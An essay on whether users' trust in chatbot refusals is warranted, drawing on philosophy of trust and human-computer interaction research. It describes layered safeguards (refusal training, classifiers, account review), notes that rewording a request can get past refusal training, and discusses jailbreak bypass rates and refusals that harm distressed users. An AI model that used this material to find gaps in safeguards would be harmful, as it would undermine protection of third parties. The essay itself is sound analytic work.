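# Warranted and unwarranted trust in AI systems that display rule-following

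## Trust, reliance and what happens when an AI system refuses

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text so that they can answer almost anything a user types. Developers also train these models to decline some requests, and they add other measures against misuse. Most of those measures are invisible to users, who mainly encounter refusals and may take them as a sign that the system follows its rules.

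### One refusal, three commitments

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a bomb. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, give the typical reply: "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Someone who reads this reply might conclude any of the following:

- The system's answers are accurate. (A program careful enough to turn down a dangerous question is presumably careful with facts as well.)
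- The system will not harm me.
- The system will not help other people harm me.

These expectations concern different behaviour, and different people hold them. Accuracy matters to anyone who acts on an answer, such as a parent looking up the dose of a medicine. Harm to the user matters most to users who are ill, young or in distress. Help for attackers matters to everybody, including people who have never opened a chatbot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) begins with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials. Many victims of such acts are third parties, people who neither use nor trust the system but can be harmed through it. Unlike disappointed users, they do not have the option to stop using the chatbot.

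The refusal of the bomb question is direct evidence only about help for attackers, and it is no evidence about medicine doses. A refusal can also harm the user. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and asked them to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The users' average was 3.64 and the professionals' was 4.07, both close to neutral. These averages deserve little weight, since the samples are small, the ratings varied widely, and the examples came from news reports and Reddit threads, where people mostly post bad experiences. Still, the paper also draws on earlier studies in which vulnerable users felt abandoned when a chatbot turned them away, which is enough to show that a refusal meant to protect a user can fail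 to do so.

### Trust, reliance and cues

Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work. A person relies on an alarm clock when she goes to bed without setting a second one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some further ingredient, but they disagree about what it is. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by how people react when they are let down. A person is disappointed if her alarm clock fails, but she may feel betrayed if a friend who promised to wake her doesn't.

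Trust here means counting on someone or something to behave in a certain way while accepting that one can be harmed if it does not. This definition leaves open the contested question of whether a chatbot can betray anybody. Reliance does not require the same attitude, since an office worker whose employer makes her use a chatbot relies on it every day, whatever she thinks of it.

Trust is also usually specific to a task. People may trust a babysitter with the children but not with the car, and the same holds for machines. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a program that scores credit applications. The loan officer and the applicant need different things from it. The loan officer risks lending to someone with a good score who then defaults, while the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate.

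Jacovi and colleagues call the thing a person counts on a "contract", and they insist that any discussion of trust in AI make the contract explicit. A plainer word is "commitment", meaning the specific behaviour a person counts on, such as "it will not help a stranger plan an attack". The word describes what the person expects and should not suggest that the program has promised anything. It also puts an obligation on the developer, as Jacovi and colleagues intend "contract" to do.

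Trustworthiness is a system's ability and disposition to keep a given commitment. Trust is a person's attitude toward the system, so people can trust a system that fails them or distrust one that would keep its commitment. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

People cannot observe a chatbot's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, which are observable features they take as signs of it, such as a polished interface, a safety label, a well-known brand or a refusal. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) explain that people can either examine the evidence systematically, which takes ability and motivation, or use a mental short-cut. Short-cuts are quick and often sensible, but they can rely on features that have little to do with quality. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people about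 the cues they noticed when judging whether to trust websites. Respondents mentioned a site's appearance most often.

### How a refusal comes about

A refusal that a user sees can come from more than one source. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about the company's model GPT-6 Astra, lists three layers of safeguards against harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse, separate programs check the traffic, and staff and software look for misuse afterwards and act against the accounts behind it.

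In the training method that Yuan and colleagues describe, OpenAI begins with a written policy for each category of risky request that defines safe and unsafe outputs. Engineers attach the policy to a sample request and have a model reason about the policy before it answers. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The engineers then remove the policy from the remaining examples and train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. After enough examples, the model produces similar reasoning without being shown the policy.

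A second stage, reinforcement learning, works by scoring. The model produces practice answers, a scoring program rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. Older refusal training gave the reward for correctly refusing or complying. OpenAI's newer method gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

*r* = *h* × *s*

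An answer that contains the full dangerous detail has *s* = 0 and so scores 0, however helpful it is. Using invented numbers, a curt "no" is perfectly safe (*s* = 1) but of little use (*h* = 0.1), so it scores 0.1. A refusal that gives its reason and points to a legitimate source of advice might reach *h* = 0.6 and score 0.6. The result is a tendency, since no line of code in the model forbids the answer about the bomb.

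That is one reason why developers add classifiers, separate programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how they work on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, stored memory and web results, so text that the user never typed can set one off. If a classifier flags a request for help with breaking into computer systems, a less capable model answers in place of the one the user chose. If it detects an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, it blocks the request outright. A block can also come after the answer has started to appear.

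The remaining layer concerns the user. At OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations that may involve planning for violence, and trained reviewers read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the case, refer it for closer investigation or ban the user, who may appeal. When a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

Account history can also change refusals. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, and its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained this adjustable boundary into GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals". Two people who send the same words may therefore get different replies, and a user who is refused cannot safely assume that others would be refused too.

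A user sees only part of this enforcement, and third parties see none of it. She sees refusals, the notice that a weaker model has taken over, an error message when a filter blocks a request, and any ban on her account. She does not see the checks that let her request through, the reviewer reading a flagged conversation, or anything that happens on other people's accounts.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had deliberately hidden a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that restricted work towards developing the most advanced language models. The model still answered such requests, but Anthropic had made the answers less effective without telling users. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon apologised and made the restriction visible. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because a visible one would take longer to make robust against probing,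 while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

The episode shows that a safeguard may be at work even when an AI system answers without refusing. It also shows that a visible refusal is useful both to honest users and to people who want to get around the safeguard, because it gives them some idea of where the safeguard lies.

### Kinds of refusal

A refusal here means a response in which an AI system declines to do all or part of what the user asked. A model may decline for safety reasons, but it may also decline because it lacks the information, which researchers call epistemic abstention. Someone who cares about accuracy should welcome abstention, since the alternative may be a confident guess. A safety refusal, by contrast, withholds an answer that the model might have been able to give correctly.

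The wording does not always make the difference clear, since "I can't help with that" fits both. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used a language model to sort the refusals by the reason they gave. In a check on 77 refusals, it agreed with human coders about 94% of the time. About 70% of the refusals appealed to harm, ethics or law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% claimed inability. The style depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. These reasons are part of the text the model produces, and developers can train a moral tone, so it would be a mistake to read them as reports of what stopped the request. In a further 2% of all cases, a filter blocked the request and returned an error,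 so the model produced no text.

Li and colleagues also classified each response by what it delivered, even when its opening words suggested something else. A model may announce a refusal and then supply the requested material, or appear to comply but supply something harmless. Anyone who judges a system by its refusals needs the same rule, because people notice the announcement but any harm comes from the content.

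Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model with the older refusal training, two versions of a question about how to set off pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the version in neutral engineering language and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although both asked for the same dangerous technical details. Refusal training had made the model's behaviour depend on the apparent intent of the request, and users can easily disguise their intent. Many innocent people ask such questions too. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone preparing a Fourth of July firework display.

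OpenAI introduced an alternative called safe-completion with GPT-5, training the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without the operational detail, and a refusal that offers a safer alternative. Given the neutral version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to supply the specifications and pointed to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals. In a comparison on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made answers safer where the user's purpose was unclear, and left safety about the same where the purpose was plainly malicious. The direction of this result is plausible, but it needs outside confirmation because OpenAI was testing its own method against its own policies. Better training of this kind can mean fewer flat refusals, so a user who treats them as a sign of safety would see fewer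 such signs as the system improved.

### Getting round the safeguards

A bypass, which the industry usually calls a jailbreak, means getting a system to provide help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. The simplest way to attempt one is to reword the request, as in the pyrotechnics example.

Testers report their results in two main ways. The bypass rate is the share of attempts, conversations or testers that achieve a bypass, and it means little unless readers know which of these the testers counted. A tester who fails all day and succeeds on the last try has a very low rate per attempt but counts as a complete success in a rate per tester, and she has the dangerous answer either way. The bypass cost is the time or money a tester needs to achieve a reliable bypass. It is closer to what a potential victim would want to know, since a determined attacker can keep trying and may need to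 succeed only once.

When people see AI systems refuse requests and come to believe that the systems will not help others do harm, does their confidence depend on how strong the safeguards are? If that confidence is misplaced, who suffers the consequences?

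## Philosophical accounts of well-placed trust

Suppose a teacher who uses a chatbot to plan her lessons asks it, out of curiosity, how to make a bomb. It refuses, and it refuses again both times she rewords the question. She concludes that the chatbot will not help a stranger plan an attack on her school, and she stops worrying about that possibility.

The chatbot might not deserve the teacher's trust, or she might lack good reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust well-grounded when its target is trustworthy, and justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. If the teacher had read careful test reports that turned out to be mistaken, her trust would be justified but not well-grounded. If she trusted the chatbot because she liked its logo, and its safeguards happened to be excellent, her trust would be well-grounded but not justified.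 It would also not be warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because she would have trusted the chatbot just as much if its safeguards had been poor.

### More trust is not the aim

Much of the funding for "trustworthy AI" is based on the idea that societies will get the full benefit of AI only if people trust it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give the example of patients who distrust a program's treatment recommendations and so do not follow them, even when the treatment would help. This reason for wanting people to trust AI applies only to good systems.

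According to Severin de Wit's *Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that people should care whether institutions deserve trust and worry less about whether they get it. On this view, a survey showing that an AI system's refusals reassure most users would be neither good nor bad news until someone had measured the system's safeguards.

O'Neill also holds that to place their trust well, people need evidence they can assess. The teacher can easily assess her three refusals, but she can learn little from them about what a determined attacker could get. She would learn much more from a technical report on the safeguards, though she may be unable to judge whether the report is any good.

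On Russell Hardin's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a person should use her evidence to estimate roughly how likely the other party is to prove trustworthy, and correct that estimate as she learns more. The teacher has made an estimate. By Hardin's standard, she should lower it after reading that testers got around the safeguards, and raise it again if the developer fixes the weakness.

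Hardin also argues that people are trustworthy out of self-interest. They want a relationship to continue, so they make the other person's interests part of their own. This theory fits a chatbot poorly but fits its developer well, since the developer wants the teacher to keep paying. But a third party pays nothing and has no relationship with the developer to continue. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may lead the developer to protect her, but that is a different motive from the one Hardin describes.

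A worse problem with Hardin's account is that it can count people as trustworthy who plainly aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He looks after the interests they would notice him neglecting but ignores one they would care about very much. A developer could similarly improve the refusals that customers see and neglect the safeguards that they don't. An account that counts this developer as trustworthy is of little use to the teacher.

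### Reasons or a reliable link

Internalists about trust think a teacher's trust in a chatbot is well placed only if her reasons are available to her, so that she can say why she trusts it. Externalists think it is enough if whatever caused her trust is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce accurate beliefs, whether or not she knows this.

Suppose a user has unknowingly picked up her attitudes toward chatbots from a friend who tests them for a living. Like him, she is wary of systems with weak safeguards and trusts those with strong ones. An externalist can call her trust justified, but an internalist cannot, because she could not give any reasons for it.

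The teacher who relies on three refusals is in the opposite position, because she can cite those refusals as her reason for trusting the system. An internalist will ask whether they are a good reason to believe it would also refuse strangers who try harder than she did. An externalist will ask whether people who trust chatbots that refuse usually end up trusting the ones with strong safeguards. If strong and weak systems alike refuse a plain request for a bomb recipe, she cannot use such refusals to tell them apart, and her trust is unwarranted on both views.

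Reasons for trust are often too numerous or subtle to list, so internalism counts much sensible trust as unwarranted. Externalism conflicts with common sense because it doesn't require people to give reasons even when a mistake would do serious harm. I expect the problem with internalism to matter less for chatbots than for friends, because a tester can write down the important facts about a chatbot's safeguards. Not every teacher needs to know these facts, but parents can fairly expect somebody at the school to have reasons for trusting the chatbot.

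Some philosophers add that trust can be rational because of the good it does. A patient in an emergency room may do well to trust the doctors because it keeps her calm. Pamela Hieronymi replies that the usefulness of trust has no bearing on whether the other party is trustworthy, and for present purposes she is surely right. The teacher may sleep better for trusting the chatbot, but her trust doesn't protect it from attack. Trust also tends to make people resist evidence against it, so she may dismiss the first report she reads of someone getting around the chatbot's rules.

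### Baier's test

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier asks whether trust is morally decent. For her, to trust someone is to depend on their good will and leave them an opportunity to do harm. She analyses trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it.

Baier's test comes from an example in which a husband trusts his wife with the care of their children. She may do as he wishes mainly because he controls the money, or she may break his trust and hide it well. Either arrangement can run smoothly for years. But if she realised that he was counting on her fear, she would look for ways to escape his power, and if he realised that she was counting on his failure to notice, he would watch her more closely. Baier concludes that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in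 the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. Fear and gullibility usually would weaken, while love and professional pride usually would not and might even grow stronger.

In the teacher's case, A is the teacher and C is her safety and that of her pupils. B has to be the developer, because the test concerns what each side is counting on in the other, and it is doubtful that a chatbot counts on anything. To keep her trust, the developer might be counting on the strength of the safeguards or on her ignorance of their weakness. To find out which, we can imagine telling her the bypass rate and that the developer knew it all along.

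In an invented example, 60 out of 100 people hired to try got working instructions within a day. The teacher had assumed that almost nobody could. When she learns this, she loses her trust and is angry that the developer kept quiet while the refusals reassured her. The developer was relying on her ignorance, so the relationship fails the test.

Now suppose that two of the 100 succeeded, after weeks of work, and that the developer had published this in plain language. The teacher never read it, but when she hears the figure, she says it is roughly what she had assumed. Her trust did not depend on her ignorance, so the relationship passes the test.

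If ten of the 100 succeed, she might still rely on the chatbot to stop pranksters but no longer rely on it to stop a determined attacker. Baier's phrase "to the extent that" allows for the partial verdict that only the trust she gave up rested on ignorance. But the test sets no threshold, so it doesn't determine whether ten is too many.

Trust can also pass Baier's test without being warranted. Another teacher might hear the figure of 60 and not mind. Baier admits that people differ in how much they will put up with, and that without a normal amount of self-respect "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass my test." A stubborn admirer's trust in a developer with terrible safeguards would pass if the developer were frank about them.

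Failing Baier's test is not conclusive either. Baier calls trust "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots were healthy, and therefore suggests that it may be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists. For example, someone who hears only that "testers got through" may lose all confidence in a system that held out against experts for weeks.

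Baier thinks people who trust security officers can properly be ignorant of some things, and can know this without losing their trust. Developers have a similar argument for secrecy, since a full account of how their classifiers work would help attackers. I think this argument justifies less secrecy than it seems to. The teacher can accept not knowing how a filter works and still object to not knowing how often it fails, and a developer can usually publish a failure rate without explaining how to cause the failure. Even secrecy about a working safeguard can go wrong. Anthropic, for instance, did not keep its hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5 after it was exposed.

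Fear is another hard case. Baier allows it a proper place when we trust our fellow citizens not to commit open crimes, and the public might likewise rely on a developer's fear of the courts. Telling the developer about this reliance would hardly make it less afraid. But if only fear of penalties kept someone to a task, Baier would say that trust had decayed into mere reliance on a threat, and that a sensible person would then leave the other party almost no discretion. A teacher cannot restrict an AI company's discretion in this way, though a regulator might be able to.

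The biggest gap in Baier's test concerns third parties. Baier worries that it handles only two people at a time and barely fits brief encounters, such as trusting a stranger in a library to be looking for books. If a chatbot user hurts someone who has never used one, the victim may have had no view about the developer for the test to examine. At most she trusted strangers in the street not to harm her, and whether they do now depends a little on what chatbots will tell them.

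Finally, the test is hard for the teacher to run on herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes it as externalist, because the result depends on what in fact sustains the trust, and notes that a person often cannot gather the necessary information without ceasing to trust. Someone else, such as a journalist or an independent tester, will often have to gather it for her.

### Taking on only what one can deliver

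On Katherine Hawley's account, as Simion and Kelp summarise it, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, whatever one's motives. This requires diligence in meeting existing commitments and caution about acquiring new ones that exceed one's competence. A commitment, for Hawley, is an obligation that someone has taken on or that a role has given them, so people can rely on behaviour that nobody is committed to. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion 2024) repeats her example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may come to rely on the sandwiches, but you have no right to feel betrayed on the day he brings none.

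Refusals resemble the sandwiches in that the teacher has observed only a regularity, but developers also publish policies that forbid help with attacks and train their models to follow them. OpenAI titled its 2026 statement on the subject *Our commitment to community safety*. Hawley allows commitments to be implicit, so a developer that advertises its safeguards seems to have taken on some obligation to keep attackers out, though how much is harder to say. If the developer suggests through its models' refusals and its announcements that nobody gets through, and it knows that some people do, then it has committed to more than it can do.

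Hawley's account implies that a developer with modest safeguards and modest claims would be more trustworthy than one with better safeguards and extravagant claims, even though the teacher's pupils would be safer with the second. Simion and Kelp raise a related objection with the example of a self-driving car that refuses to commit to driving anyone anywhere. The car has no unfulfilled commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy. Hawley's account helps detect overclaiming, but the teacher also needs the safeguards to work.

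Trusting someone does not always mean expecting them to keep their commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a counterexample from Andrew Kirton, about an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, and the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty. The rescuers followed it, and he felt betrayed. A distressed user may feel similarly betrayed when a chatbot turns them away because of a rule.

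In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen reports Karen Jones's view that trustworthy people treat someone's dependence on them as a reason to do what that person is counting on. In her 2012 article *Trustworthiness*, Jones also describes a richer kind of trustworthiness, in which a person reliably signals what others can count on her for. A chatbot's refusal is a very incomplete signal of this kind. The teacher learns that the chatbot declined her request, but not the circumstances in which it would have complied. A developer that met Jones's standard would also tell people what they should not count on. Because a weak system can refuse as politely as a strong one, people would still have to judge whether to believe such signals.

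### When people stop asking

The teacher formed an opinion about the chatbot and then stopped thinking about the matter, which Nguyen considers a form of trust in its own right. Trusting something in this sense means relying on it while being generally disposed not to question it. A climber who trusts her rope does not think about whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes also relies on the ground, because there is nowhere else to step, but she tests every foothold and does not yet trust it.

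Nguyen thinks that creatures with limited time and attention often need to trust in this way, and that seems right. Teachers who had to re-examine the safeguards of every program they used would have little time for anything else. The danger is that something may change after people stop questioning it. Nguyen notes that climbers who wonder about an old rope care much more about what that particular rope has been through than about its manufacturer's intentions. A chatbot also has a history. The developer may replace the model, and attackers may find a new way around its safeguards, while the teacher's screen looks the same.

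An AI system's refusal might do harm, even when it is good evidence for trusting the system at the time, if it persuades people to stop checking. Unquestioning trust can still be reasonable where someone else keeps questioning the system and can warn others.

### Can anyone trust an AI system?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) argues that it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all. It responds to the European Commission's expert group, which had recommended building a relationship of trust with AI. Some accounts of trust require the other party to have certain emotions, and others require that we can hold them responsible. AI meets neither requirement. It does satisfy a third, "rational" account, but Ryan argues that this account describes only reliance. On this view, calling AI trustworthy would diminish the value of trust between people, encourage us to treat machines as human, and shift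 responsibility away from those who develop and use them.

Simion and Kelp reply, in effect, that accounts with these results are too closely modelled on human beings. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions. Others come from history. Knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut well, which helps explain why knives still exist. When the two kinds of function conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the one that comes from history. Suppose someone designs a cancer-detection program that cannot recognise the most ordinary tumours. It works as designed, but programs of this kind exist because they find tumours, so it fails the obligation that comes from its history.

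The implications for chatbots are not obvious. Chatbots exist largely because they answer questions, so answering is an easy function to establish. Developers clearly intend chatbots to refuse attackers, but whether refusing also has the right sort of history is less clear, though plausibly no large company could have kept selling a chatbot that gave out bomb recipes on request. If refusing lacked that history and answering took priority, a chatbot that helped an attacker might be working properly.

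J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised a similar difficulty about YouTube's recommendation system, which might be excellent at its function of keeping people watching while also spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that such a system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out a murder. This is consistent, but it means that hearing a chatbot called "trustworthy" should not reassure a third party until she knows what it is trustworthy for.

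The other main objection concerns betrayal. In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song argues that trustworthiness requires good will. According to Song, only trust can be betrayed, so if we can trust AI systems, they can betray us, which seems absurd. Kelp and Simion answer that disappointment and betrayal involve different kinds of expectation. We predict that a colleague will bring sandwiches, but we think that someone who made a promise ought to keep it. Since there are facts about how an AI system ought to work, we can have the second kind of expectation of it too. They add that people ordinarily speak of trusting a well-maintained car, and that any theory that rules this out has to explain why everybody is mistaken.

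I find neither side's case conclusive. "The filter ought to have caught that" expresses more than a prediction, but we say the same of smoke alarms, and few people feel betrayed when one fails. If Ryan is right, the teacher has relied on the chatbot where she thought she was trusting it. Either way, she needs to know whether it will stop an attacker, though whom she may blame depends on which side is right.

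### Trusting the developer

One natural answer is that she trusted the developer all along. Nguyen attributes a view of this kind to Sanford Goldberg, that someone who feels betrayed when a phone fails really feels betrayed by the company that made it. This view makes most of the accounts above easier to apply, because companies have interests and can make promises, and their staff can conceal things. The teacher would not have to believe that the company is fond of her, either. O'Neill points out that we can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting good will, and the same could be true of engineers.

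It would also answer Ryan's worry about responsibility. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) criticizes AI companies for marketing their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility when those products fail. If people are trusting the company, it is unfair for the company to invite that trust in its advertising and then reject it in its terms of service.

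But trust in the developer is not enough. Nguyen objects to Goldberg that some technologies, such as machine learning, have outgrown their makers' ability to understand or control them. Chatbots fit this description well, since training makes a model tend to refuse dangerous requests but does not guarantee that it will. An honest, hard-working developer can still release a system that a patient attacker can get round. Song proposes trusting the whole network of people and machines, provided that the people have good will and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every part of it meets that standard. A similar worry applies to safeguards, since a dangerous request may get through a gap between a filter and a reviewer even when both work as intended.

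The teacher therefore needs evidence about both the developer and the system. She would want to know whether the developer publishes and repairs its failures, and whether it claims more than it can deliver. She would also want to know how well the system held up against people who were seriously trying to get past it. The three refusals she has seen are a little evidence about the system and almost none about the developer.

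## How researchers test whether trust is caused by trustworthiness

A professional tester could measure how well the teacher's chatbot resists attackers, but finding out whether that resistance has anything to do with her trust requires studying the teacher as well. Researchers in human-computer interaction have developed ways to do this, taking much of their vocabulary from older work on autopilots and factory controls.

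### Too much trust and too little

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on why people rely on machines when they shouldn't and reject them when they could help. In one accident it cites, pilots trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. In another, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

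Lee and See say people misuse a machine when they rely on it inappropriately, and disuse it when they reject what it can do. Misuse here is an honest mistake, unlike an attacker's misuse of a chatbot. A school might repeat the pilots' misuse by dropping its own precautions because chatbots refuse bomb questions, or the mill operators' disuse by banning a chatbot with excellent safeguards after one alarming headline.

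Both errors depend partly on how well a person's trust fits the machine. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities, and overtrust as trust that exceeds those capabilities. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better machines from worse ones. Suppose three chatbots would stop 20, 50 and 90 out of 100 people who each spent a day trying to get attack instructions. Someone who expects every chatbot to stop 50 is perfectly calibrated about the second, but her trust has no resolution. Someone who expects 30, 60 and 100 overestimates each by 10 but can tell the three apart.

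Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function of a machine. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a program that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss. But its mistakes are not random. A user who learns from an explanation of how the program works that it does better on some kinds of question can sensibly trust it on those, although its overall score has not changed. Similarly, the teacher could trust her chatbot to turn down idle questions and still doubt that it would stop a patient attacker.

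### Changing the system to see whether trust changes

Good calibration, resolution and specificity mean that trust matches ability, but they don't explain why. Jacovi and colleagues include the cause in their definition of warranted trust. A person's trust in an AI model is warranted if some change in the model's ability to keep the commitment could, in theory, change that trust.

Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a user who trusts a program's predictions because it has a polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but the interface does nothing to improve the predictions. If engineers made the model worse and left the interface unchanged, this user would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted. If she had trusted it because it performed well, a change in performance would have affected her trust. This is a practical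 concern, and Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

A survey of the whole market could easily miss that people are judging AI programs by their screens. Expensive programs tend to have better-looking screens and also work better on average, so these people's trust will seem to follow quality. It may even have good resolution by Lee and See's standard, meaning that differences in trust match differences in capability. Researchers can detect the mistake only by changing the model and keeping everything else the same.

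Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose a test in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for instance by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle.
3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted.

Distrust is likewise warranted when it is caused by a system's inability to keep a commitment. Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want people to have this kind of distrust, because it lets people use an imperfect system for what it does well.

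### Two chatbots that refuse alike

Suppose two chatbots, Oak and Reed, refuse a plain request for a bomb recipe in exactly the same words. A tester needs about 200 hours to find a reliable bypass for Oak and about 20 minutes for Reed. Out of 100 people who each spend a day attacking, Oak stops 90 and Reed stops 5. These figures are invented, though real systems also differ in how hard they are to bypass. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use one of the chatbots for a week and ask it the bomb question at least once. They then ask the volunteers how many of 100 such attackers their chatbot would stop. Both groups answer 90 on average.

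Because the volunteers were randomly assigned to chatbots, comparing the groups can replace measuring trust before and after a change. The chatbots differ by 85 in how many of every 100 attackers they stop, but the volunteers trust them equally. Their trust that the chatbot will stop a determined attacker is therefore unwarranted, at least over this range.

The researchers then give a third group a version of Reed without any refusal training or filters. It answers the bomb question in full, the volunteers are alarmed, and their average estimate drops to 10. So the volunteers' trust does respond to the safeguards, but only to how the safeguards handle direct requests. Trust that the chatbot "will turn down anyone who simply asks" is warranted, but the volunteers are mistaken to assume that it will also turn down people who do more than ask.

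This third group also shows a weakness in the definition. If trust counts as warranted whenever some possible change to the system would shift it, almost any trust will qualify, because people notice when a chatbot starts giving instructions for making bombs. The three-step test is more useful here because it measures how much trust shifts. But the size of the shift depends on what the researchers changed and how drastically, so a result such as "trust fell by half" means little unless they also report those details.

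The outcome also depends on how people could learn about the change. If the researchers secretly weakened Oak and questioned its users a minute later, no one would change their estimate, however sensible their reasons for trusting it. If the researchers waited until newspapers had published new test results, many users might change theirs. Trust in the same chatbot could therefore be warranted in a country where independent testers publish their findings and unwarranted in one where they don't.

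### Right for the wrong reason

Oak's users believe that it would stop 90 of 100 attackers, and they are right. Their trust is calibrated but unwarranted, since they would have said the same of Reed. Jacovi and colleagues accept this possibility and note that such trust will not be betrayed, because the system is able to keep the commitment. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about online shopping. A customer who knows little about the quality of the products may trust a website to some degree because it is attractive, and that amount of trust may still be appropriate.

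Warranted trust can also be miscalibrated. For example, users might read independent test reports on Oak and Reed but assume that real attackers give up more easily than paid testers. Their estimates would rise and fall with the strength of the safeguards but still be too high.

| | Calibrated | Not calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted** | Readers of test reports expect Oak to stop 90 attackers and Reed to stop 5. | Readers of test reports expect Oak to stop 99 attackers and Reed to stop 40. |
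| **Unwarranted** | Oak's users expect it to stop 90 attackers because it refused them. | Reed's users expect it to stop 90 attackers because it refused them. |

Someone living near Oak's users is equally safe from attackers whichever row they are in, but the row matters when Oak is next updated. If the developer weakens Oak's safeguards but keeps the refusals, its users will still expect it to stop 90 attackers, and their trust will become miscalibrated. The over-optimistic readers of test reports are wrong today, but they would lower their estimates when the next report came out.

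Researchers often blur this distinction. Jacovi and colleagues themselves remark that people sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", and Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, treat the two as the same. Of the 65 papers in Mehrotra and colleagues' review, 16 used the term "calibrated trust", eight "appropriate reliance" and six "warranted trust", and the reviewers found that the field often uses such terms interchangeably. One definition they list calls trust appropriate when the probability that a person gives to the system keeping a commitment equals the real probability:

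*p*(believed) = *p*(actual)

This equation defines calibration, and Oak's users satisfy it exactly. A study that uses it cannot show that trust is warranted unless the researchers also change the system or compare systems that differ only in trustworthiness.

### Why a refusal is better evidence than a polished screen

A chatbot's safeguards produce its refusals. If a developer removed the refusal training and the filters, the chatbot would start to answer plain requests for dangerous material, and users who made such requests would notice. Trust based on refusals therefore has a causal link to trustworthiness that trust based on a polished interface lacks, since a designer can improve the interface without changing the safeguards. But the link runs only through the handling of direct requests, and a developer can strengthen or weaken the other safeguards without changing the wording of the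 refusals.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from how a system reaches its decisions. A doctor, for example, seems more trustworthy when she cites respectable studies. To gain intrinsic trust, a user must understand the system's real reasoning, and it must match her own idea of good reasoning. A layperson may therefore have no intrinsic trust in even a very simple program if the task needs expert knowledge.

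When a system gives a moral reason for a refusal, the user has no way to check that reason against the process that produced the refusal, even though the reason can seem to reveal how the system reasoned.

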